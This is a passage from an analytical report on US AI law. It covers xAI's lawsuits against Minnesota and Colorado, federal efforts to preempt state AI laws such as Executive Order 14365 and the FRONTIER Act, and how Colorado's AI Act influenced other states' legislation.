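The judge twice declined to block the law but did not settle this dispute. xAI sued only five days before the law took effect on 1 August and asked for emergency relief two days after suing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) declined to block the law immediately on 31 July because xAI's delay suggested that the harm was not urgent. On 4 September, the judge denied a preliminary injunction for the same reason and found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the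 Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit the same day. In February that court had upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask for one, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. xAI waited less than three months, so it can argue that its case is different. But even a win on that point would not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

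Delay may be less of a problem for xAI in Colorado. It sued almost two years after Polis signed the 2024 Act, but the parties have since agreed to a schedule, and the court has little reason to fault xAI for following it. If xAI misses the 28-day deadline after the final rules, Colorado could cite the Minnesota decision against it.

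## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025, the Trump administration and members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had overridden a state AI law, though federal pressure had probably stopped some bills from passing.

Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issued with authority from Congress can override a state law, so a president cannot void one by announcement. This override, called preemption, is express when a statute states it. Courts can also infer it, either because federal rules fill the whole subject (field preemption) or because the state law conflicts with them (conflict preemption). An express clause can set a floor, as HIPAA does, which leaves stricter state laws in place, or a ceiling, which displaces them too.

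| Federal attempt | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Legal effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | July 2025 | Rejected by the Senate | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | 11 December 2025 | In force | None directly; it directs lawsuits and restricts some funding |
| White House framework | 20 March 2026 | Recommendation to Congress | None |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft | None |
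| FTC policy statement | 1 July 2026 | Proposed | None, even if adopted, unless a court agrees with it |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | In committee | None unless Congress passes it |

### The moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. The ban would have been a very broad form of express preemption, because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

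Senators rewrote the ban to tie it to BEAD, a federal programme for internet connections. They presented it as a condition on $500 million of new money, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the wording probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. She said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

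The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Supporters then looked to the annual defence bill to revive it. In a letter dated 26 November 2025, members of Congress told their leaders that they strongly opposed doing so (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). President Trump signed his executive order 15 days later.

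### Executive Order 14365

The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" from the BEAD funding left over after they have paid for their internet connections.

An executive order binds federal agencies, not states. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but the Justice Department could already do that, and the order adds no new legal grounds. Without a federal AI statute to cite, the task force must rely on the Constitution or on a conflict with an older federal law. The department has since joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 Act, but Colorado replaced that Act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

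States could also challenge the funding condition. Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires it to state clearly any condition it attaches to money for the states. Congress never told states that they could lose their broadband grants over an AI law. A state could add that the Senate rejected a similar condition five months before the order, although courts usually infer little from a failed proposal. The administration's best reply is that the broadband statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states use leftover money.

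Even a valid funding condition would not void a state's AI law, because the state could keep the law and lose the money. But the order has been more useful to the administration as a threat than as a source of law, because legislators have to decide before they know how a court would rule. In Virginia, a committee chairman assessed AI bills by whether they put broadband funds at risk.

The administration has also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Doug Fiefia's HB 286 failed in Utah after the White House opposed it, but he later defeated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

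### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt many state laws. The recommendations have no legal force and were meant to tell Congress what legislation the president would like to sign.

Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the plan, while state lawmakers criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The plan put laws at risk in both Democratic and Republican states. EPIC, the privacy group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Blackburn, who had turned against the moratorium, released the first legislative text for a federal framework. According to MultiState, the text covers consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual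 property.

### The FTC's proposed statement

Executive Order 14365 also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, preempts state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC singles out Colorado's AI Act as the kind of law that is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

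The order relies on a claim of conflict preemption. Its theory is that when a state makes a developer adjust accurate outputs to avoid disparate impact, the state is making the developer deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

The theory fits hiring tools badly. A CV score of 62 is a prediction about an applicant, and a software firm that stops penalising employment gaps has not lied to anyone. The firm could also explain the change to the hospital chain that bought the tool, so that nobody was misled. It is also hard to argue that Congress wanted the federal ban to be the only one, because states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's for decades.

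EPIC told the FTC that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is slightly too broad, because a valid FTC regulation could override a conflicting state law. But a policy statement announces how an agency reads the law, without the force of a regulation, and courts do not have to agree. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration, which had declared in the introduction to a rule that its labelling rules preempted state lawsuits over drug warnings.

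The timing is also odd, because Colorado had repealed its duty of care about seven weeks before the FTC's vote, and the 2026 Act does not require anyone to change an output. If the commission adopts the statement, a company could quote it in court against another state's law, but it would be of little use against Colorado's.

### The June draft

Only Congress can settle the matter with an express preemption clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of models.

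A document from Trahan's office named some of the laws the draft would preempt, including California's AB 2013, on training-data summaries, and part of another California law on watermarking. The office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier-developer laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal duties would replace state ones. Roll Call notes that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

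The line between development and use is hard to draw. Texas's HB 149 prohibits both developing and deploying AI with the intent to discriminate. Under the draft, Texas could probably have kept enforcing the ban against a lender that used such a system, but the company that built it could have argued that the state was regulating development. Colorado's 2026 Act might have had a similar problem. It requires developers to tell customers what categories of data they used to train a tool, much like the disclosure in AB 2013.

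More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan dropped much of the draft and introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals only with catastrophic risk from the most capable models. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The very largest developers would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods.

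Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosing how a developer handles catastrophic risks, and what its safety tests found;
- outside audits, verification or certification related to those risks;
- reporting safety incidents to a government.

Section 9(c) contains four savings clauses, which are provisions that protect state laws from preemption. States could still:

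- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate companies and people who use AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, as long as this puts no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI;
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years. Section 9 has no expiry date.

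The ban on state rules would also cover more companies than the federal duties would. Section 9(d) defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, unless they only deploy it. Most federal duties would apply only to large frontier developers, a category limited to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. For example, California now requires a company that has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue of $600 million to publish a safety framework. If that company had spent only $800 million on AI development over three years, the bill would stop California from requiring the framework without creating a federal requirement to replace it. The Commerce Department could raise the spending threshold by regulation but not lower it, so this gap could grow.

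### Colorado, California and Texas under section 9

Nearly all of Colorado's 2026 Act would survive. The savings clause for use protects the requirements for notices, explanations and human reviews, because they apply to companies that use AI. The clause less clearly protects the documentation requirements, which apply to developers. However, those requirements would survive without it, because they concern the risks of a hiring or lending tool and section 9(b) covers only catastrophic risks. The same reasoning would probably protect Colorado's Act if a hospital chain built its own CV tool and so became a developer.

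The federal Act would preempt most of SB 53. The law's requirements for safety frameworks, risk assessment summaries and incident reports fall within the three areas, and *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists it as a target along with the New York and Illinois laws. A state might argue, weakly, that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they have been in force since January 2026 and would predate the federal Act. The argument is weak because section 9(b) forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as adopt them, but the drafters could have avoided it by leaving out "new".

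SB 53's whistleblower protection should survive, since it does not require disclosures, audits or incident reports. This could be important because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to criticism in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

In exchange, the federal bill would require yearly audits, which California's SB 53 does not, and would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and to sue for up to $1 million per violation per day.

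Almost all of Texas's HB 149 would remain in force. Its bans on harmful purposes fall outside the three areas, although the clause for general laws would not protect them because they apply to developers and single out AI. Other savings clauses protect its rules for state agencies and its ban on AI made to produce child sexual abuse material.

| State provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
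| Colorado's duties on deployers | Survive | Survive |
| Colorado's documents from developers | Uncertain | Survive |
| California's frameworks and incident reports | Displaced for three years | Displaced |
| California's whistleblower protection | Probably displaced for three years | Probably survives |
| Texas's bans, applied to deployers | Survive | Survive |
| Texas's bans, applied to developers | Uncertain | Survive |

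Section 9(b) also would not block some of the changes that California is considering. It would bar compulsory audits and faster incident reports, but not a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because that is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. A developer could instead claim conflict preemption, arguing that a state shutdown order would interfere with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers. The bill makes those powers exclusive only among federal officials, so a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to exclude states too.

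### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

On 19 November Trahan's office published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Illinois, for example, could keep an audit rule stricter than the federal one.

State and federal laws are hard to compare when one is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose federal law required a report within five days of any loss of control, and a state required one within three days, but only if somebody was injured. The state's shorter deadline would protect people better, but its law would cover fewer incidents. A court comparing the laws as a whole would have to weigh speed against coverage, with no obvious way to do so. If it compared them part by part, the company would have to report every loss of control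 within five days, and any that injured somebody within three.

People will sometimes disagree about whether a state rule adds protection or reduces it. For example, a state could require a developer to publish more detail about how its model fails, which would help outside researchers but might also help someone misuse the model.

Congress would have to choose who decides whether a state AI law is more protective than the federal one. The Commerce Department would have the technical staff, but under an administration that opposes state AI laws, it could find that none was more protective. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and may disagree with one another until the Supreme Court takes a case. Health privacy law offers a partial model. Federal rules list how a state law can be "more stringent" than HIPAA, such as by giving patients greater access to their records. A similar list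 for AI would settle the easy cases, but courts would still have to resolve those in which a state law's deadlines were more protective and its definitions less so, or the reverse.

A floor would also give up much of the uniformity that companies want.

### One national rule or many experiments

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue for a single federal framework. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among their main reasons. Trahan's office also argued that standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers should be federal because the federal government can carry them out better. Few states could pay for as much expertise as the June draft would support at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, compared with $15 million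 now, according to an FAQ from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

Another argument for a federal statute has little to do with the states. The Institute for Law & AI criticised the federal government for acting hastily against one AI company, using improvised powers and giving the company no due process. The institute wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make today's minimum protections the maximum. He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government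 that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The state legislators who wrote to Congress said a freeze would keep them from responding while AI was advancing quickly. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

The case for one national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer releases the same model everywhere, and a weapon designed with its help in one state could kill people in another, so the effects of a California experiment can reach other states. The case is weaker for hiring notices, whose effects are mostly local and which a state can change if they turn out badly. The FRONTIER Act draws the line in roughly the right place, but it has a fault under Steinhauser's test, because it stops states from regulating some developers that it does not regulate itself.

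### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast describes it as the leading bill in the House and says its sponsors are rewriting it to protect stronger state laws. But Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework, not necessarily from Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

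The Senate has no published bill text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks among the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also place a duty of care on the most advanced developers, but for catastrophic risks rather than for discrimination, which the duty in Colorado's 2024 Act covered. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

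Any bill will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, which requires some support from both parties. It will also need Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A floor that keeps stricter state laws would suit many Democrats but would not deliver the light national standard that Trump has asked for. A ceiling would come closer to that standard, but Democratic leaders would have to agree to bring it to a vote. Under Executive Order 14365, the administration can keep suing states and threatening their broadband money whether or not a bill passes.

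## What other legislatures have taken from Colorado

No other state has enacted a law with the main duties of Colorado's 2024 Act, and none appears to have copied the 2026 Act yet. Some of the 2024 Act's definitions have spread to other states. Montana, for example, put them in a law that also limits the state's power to regulate AI.

### Bills that resembled the 2024 Act

Gluck and colleagues counted roughly two dozen broad bills on automated decisions in 2025, 19 of which never got past introduction. Their supplement lists five that passed at least one chamber: Virginia's HB 2094, Connecticut's SB 2, New York's S 1169 and two in California. Only Virginia's reached a governor, who vetoed it.

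Many states carry bills over into the next year, so some of these returned in 2026. On 3 March, IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 19 active bills on automated decisions in nine states, counting matching House and Senate bills once.

The tracker sorts duties into 12 categories, and Colorado's 2024 Act had duties in eight of them. Bills in Massachusetts, Nebraska, Hawaii and Illinois also had duties in eight. The Massachusetts and Nebraska bills divided them between developers and deployers, as Colorado's Act did. Hawaii's SB 59 and Illinois's SB 2203 put every duty on deployers, so they probably followed another model.

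Massachusetts's H 97 was nearly a copy of Colorado's law. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it included the duty of care, the yearly impact assessment and the 90-day deadline for reporting discrimination to the attorney general. The bill failed, as did New York's A 768, which would have required risk policies and regular impact assessments.

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, describes New York's S 1169 as "Colorado-style". But the bill was much stricter, because it would have banned high-risk systems that discriminated or had not passed an independent audit, and would have let people sue. New York's Senate passed it in 2025 and 2026, but the Assembly did not pass it in either year.

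California's AB 1018 is harder to trace to Colorado, because its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had introduced a similar bill in 2023, before Colorado's existed. She and Colorado's Robert Rodriguez later belonged to the same working group of legislators, so either could have borrowed ideas from the other.

### Bills since May 2026

Most legislatures had finished or nearly finished their 2026 sessions when Governor Jared Polis signed the 2026 Act on 14 May, so other states have had little chance to copy it. Legislators are still filing bills for 2027. None of the bills discussed here uses the Act's phrase "materially influence".

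At about the time Colorado repealed its duty of care, a New Jersey legislator filed S 4279, which would prohibit automated decision systems that result in a disparate impact on a protected class (LexBlog, 2026). That goes further than Colorado's 2024 Act, under which an unintended disparity was not by itself a breach. In November, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* (Brodner, 2026) reported on four bills about AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions. New Jersey's legislative session runs for two years, so bills filed in 2026 can still pass in 2027.

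California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, looks more like the 2026 Act. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a person corroborate the output. The employer must also tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision and, on request, describe the data it used.

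Like Colorado's 2026 Act, California's SB 947 combines human review with a notice after an adverse decision. But SB 947 requires the review before an employer fires a worker, while a rejected applicant in Colorado has to request it afterwards. The bill also grew out of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, so its resemblance to the Colorado Act is weak evidence of copying.

Connecticut's Senate passed SB 5 on 21 April, ten days before Rodriguez introduced Colorado's replacement bill. Connecticut's legislators could have read the draft that Colorado's working group published in March, but their test for hiring software ("meaningfully alters") is worded differently from Colorado's, and they left out the draft's requirements for an explanation and a review.

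The table also includes some laws on narrower subjects, to show which models did spread.

| State | Bill | Model followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | HB 2094 (2025) | 2024 Act, with more exemptions | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| Texas | HB 1709 (2025) | 2024 Act, stricter in places | Died; HB 149 replaced it |
| Connecticut | SB 2 (2025) | Written alongside Colorado's bill | Passed the Senate only |
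| Massachusetts | H 97 | 2024 Act, closely | Failed by August 2026 |
| Nebraska | LB 642 | Probably the 2024 Act | Active in March 2026; no enactment reported |
| New York | A 768 / S 1962 | Probably the 2024 Act | Failed by August 2026 |
| New York | S 1169 / A 8884 | Partly the 2024 Act, plus audits and private lawsuits | Passed the Senate twice; failed |
| California | AB 1018 | Sponsor's own earlier bills | Passed the Assembly; died in August 2026 |
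| California | SB 420 | Similar duties; origin unclear | Passed the Senate in 2025; no enactment reported |
| Montana | SB 212 (2025) | 2024 Act's definitions only | Enacted |
| Utah | SB 226 (2025) | Part of the 2024 Act's definitions | Enacted |
| Connecticut | SB 5 (2026) | Mixed; its frontier provisions follow California | Enacted in May 2026 |
| New Jersey | S 4279 (2026) | Ban on disparate impact | Filed in May 2026 |
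| California | SB 947 (2026) | California's vetoed SB 7 | Enacted in September 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | California's SB 53, plus audits | Enacted in July 2026 |
| Alabama | HB 351 (2026) | Virginia's 2021 privacy law | Enacted |
| Oklahoma | SB 546 (2026) | Virginia's 2021 privacy law | Enacted |

### Definitions without the duties

Gluck and colleagues call Colorado's definitions "quietly influential". They say the terms "high-risk" and "consequential decision" shaped laws in both Republican and Democratic states, although no state enacted Colorado's whole model in 2025. Their examples include Utah's SB 226 and laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas.

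Montana's SB 212 creates a "right to compute", which stops the state from restricting the development or use of AI without a compelling government interest. But it also requires some operators of critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. Whether an AI system needs one depends on a "substantial factor" test apparently taken from Colorado's 2024 Act, though Colorado has since repealed that wording.

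But a shared term does not always show that one state copied another. The 2024 Act defined a consequential decision partly by its "legal or similarly significant effect", and privacy laws already used almost the same words. Gluck and colleagues note that several states' privacy rules on automated decisions came from efforts that began before Colorado's Act. New Jersey's draft privacy rules, for instance, would require a yearly risk assessment and an opt-out for automated profiling with significant effects. Colorado and New Jersey may both have drawn on the same older laws.

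### How a state law spreads

Most state legislatures have small staffs and short sessions, so sponsors of AI bills usually borrow text from a colleague in another state or from an outside group. The multistate working group helped Colorado's model spread this way, which explains why three states' bills contained technical exceptions in nearly the same words.

Interest groups write model bills too. The American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members are mostly conservative legislators and companies, publishes a model Right to Compute Act. A model bill saves a sponsor work and comes with allies who will testify for it. Consumer and labour groups supported the 2024 Act, but it also had organised opponents who could send the same objections to every state that considered a copy.

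Governors then decide which versions become law. Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, and Ned Lamont twice stopped Connecticut's by threatening a veto. But a veto can help a legislative approach spread by forcing its supporters to find a version that other governors will accept. After Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, legislators produced the lighter SB 53, and New York then brought its RAISE Act into line with it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) call this a "Sacramento effect" in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

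Companies that expect to be regulated often push for states to adopt matching laws. According to Engine, OpenAI opposed earlier frontier bills but endorsed Illinois's, describing it as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set a national standard. On automated decisions, Crenshaw complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily" from similar state and federal frameworks. Pressure for matching definitions may therefore lead Colorado to adopt other states' definitions rather than spread its own. California's and Colorado's rules take effect on the same day with what Zweifel-Keegan calls "vastly different thresholds", so a third state could not match both.

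A state law can also spread without any other legislature acting. In an analysis reported by PYMNTS, Mintz argues that software vendors nationwide may adopt Colorado's documentation practices because their Colorado customers will ask for the documents. That seems likely for a vendor that sells one product everywhere. It would do little for a rejected applicant in another state, because the vendor's documents go to the employer, who would not owe her an explanation.

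### The comparison with Virginia's privacy law

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act is the best recent example of a state technology law that others copied. Virginia enacted it in March 2021, and it was the second comprehensive state privacy law, after California's. It lets people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold on them, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give companies time to fix a violation.

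Much of the Virginia model came from a bill that had repeatedly failed in Washington state, and Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted Virginia's version. By mid-2024, 17 more states had enacted laws with the same basic structure. In March 2026, Law360 reported that the patchwork of privacy laws was growing for the first time in nearly two years. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists new acts in Oklahoma and Alabama that both cover automated decisions.

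The 2026 Act resembles Virginia's law in several ways that could help it spread. Both rely on notices and correction, leave enforcement to the attorney general and give companies a chance to fix violations. Both also passed by large majorities after businesses had helped to shape them. Colorado, Utah and Connecticut all enacted laws similar to Virginia's before Virginia's took effect in 2023, so the lack of experience with the 2026 Act need not stop legislators from copying it.

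| Time since signing | Virginia's privacy law | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 7 months | 1 state had followed | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 3 states had followed | 0 (repealed 3 days short of 2 years) | Not until May 2028 |

The gap at two years is large enough to matter. Virginia's law had the support of major technology companies and the state's governor. Colorado's governor asked for changes to the 2024 Act on the day he signed it, so a sponsor in another state would have had to defend a law that Colorado was already planning to rewrite. The gap at seven months means very little, because only Colorado had followed Virginia by then.

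The comparison with privacy laws also fails because Donald Trump has threatened to withhold broadband money over AI laws, which no president did over a privacy law. Under a privacy law, a company can also answer most requests through one website, whereas a law on decisions about people covers hiring, lending and housing, each of which has its own regulators and lobbyists.

States that have copied Virginia's privacy law also have less need for an act like Colorado's, because they already give people some right over automated decisions. Their legislators can amend the privacy law, as Connecticut did in 2025, instead of passing a separate act. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* predicts that attorneys general will use the limits on profiling in privacy laws as a de facto way to enforce AI rules. Most of these laws exclude job applicants, though, so a state that wanted to protect them would still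 have a reason to look at Colorado's act.

### Is the comprehensive model finished?

Several observers, including Brennen, think so, or nearly so. In March, before the repeal, Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) found that the momentum for comprehensive laws had "fizzled". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), which charts the laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, lists only one under high-risk AI, the now-repealed Colorado Act.

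The table supports this view as far as enacted laws go, since none of the broad bills became law in Republican or Democratic states. But legislators have kept trying. New York's Senate passed its bill twice, and early in 2026 Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted 12 bills in eight states with a right to appeal an automated decision. Some of the 2024 Act's duties also exist elsewhere under privacy law, since California requires risk assessments and Connecticut requires impact assessments for certain profiling. The approach that has failed is a single statute that puts a duty of care and all the related paperwork on every kind of deployer.

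Governor Polis called the 2026 Act "a model for the rest of the country", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). No state in the table has followed it, but most legislatures will not have a real chance to do so until their 2027 sessions. Polis's praise is weak evidence that the Act is a model, because he had just signed it.

The idea of human review also predates the 2026 Act. Most of the 12 earlier bills that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted would have let a human reviewer overturn a decision. If one of those bills passes in 2027, Polis might reasonably claim some credit, but its sponsor may have written it before Colorado's replacement existed. A bill that copied something distinctive, such as the standards for reviewers or the rules for dividing liability between developer and deployer, would be better evidence of Colorado's influence.

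### The move to narrower subjects

Legislatures appear to have moved to narrower subjects, which is the explanation that best fits the table. Gluck and colleagues describe this shift, as does Engine. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) lists companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in professional services among the main subjects of new laws, though it also includes automated decisions. States can still copy one another quickly. Most of the 14 companion chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026 built on the two that California and New York had passed the year before. They spread much faster than Virginia's privacy law did, so a general reluctance to regulate AI cannot explain why no other state followed Colorado.

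Colorado's own legislature moved in the same direction. In the session that replaced the 2024 Act, it also passed a chatbot law, limits on AI in psychotherapy, and HB 1139, which regulates health insurers. According to Engine, HB 1139 requires a qualified person to make the final decision whenever AI recommends denying coverage. Patients therefore get a human decision without having to ask for one, which is more protection than the 2026 Act gives job applicants.

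Narrower laws are not always weaker. Oregon's chatbot law lets individuals sue, which neither of Colorado's acts allowed.

Some narrower bills failed too. Steptoe reports that New York bills to require yearly impact assessments from lenders and yearly disparate-impact tests from landlords did not pass. Each covered only one industry but kept the kind of preventive check that businesses had opposed in Colorado. The narrow laws that passed more often require a notice or a human decision, or ban a particular practice. Illinois's compulsory audits for frontier developers are an exception, but they apply to very few companies. Opponents of the 2024 Act therefore probably objected to more than its breadth.

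### What Colorado caused

Colorado's repeal in May 2026 cannot explain decisions that other states had already made. Texas legislators replaced their Colorado-style bill in March 2025, and Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed his state's version ten days later. Gluck and colleagues described the move away from broad frameworks that October.

Colorado may still have influenced Texas and Virginia, where opponents could point to the trouble the 2024 Act was already having in Colorado. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since Youngkin's stated objections about innovation and small firms would have applied to Virginia's bill even without Colorado's.

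MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* (2026) attributes the loss of momentum to White House pressure and legal challenges. These may explain part of what happened in 2026, but Texas and Virginia acted before Trump's executive order in December 2025 and xAI's suit against Colorado in April 2026.

The funding threat also does not explain well which states acted. Brennen found that by 1 July the states that had enacted AI laws in 2026 had an average of $742 million in federal broadband funding, compared with $921 million for the other states. Adding California, which was widely expected to pass AI laws later in the year, to the first group would reverse that pattern, so it is weak evidence that states with more to lose were more cautious. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have affected what states regulated more than which states acted. Trump's order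 exempted child safety, which could have made chatbots a less risky subject for legislators than discrimination, although they would probably have taken up chatbots anyway.

New York comes closest to a test of the repeal's effect. Its Senate passed S 1169 in 2025, before Colorado repealed its 2024 Act, and the bill went to the Assembly again in June 2026, a few weeks after the repeal. The Assembly didn't pass the bill either time, so the repeal doesn't seem to have changed the result, at least in New York.
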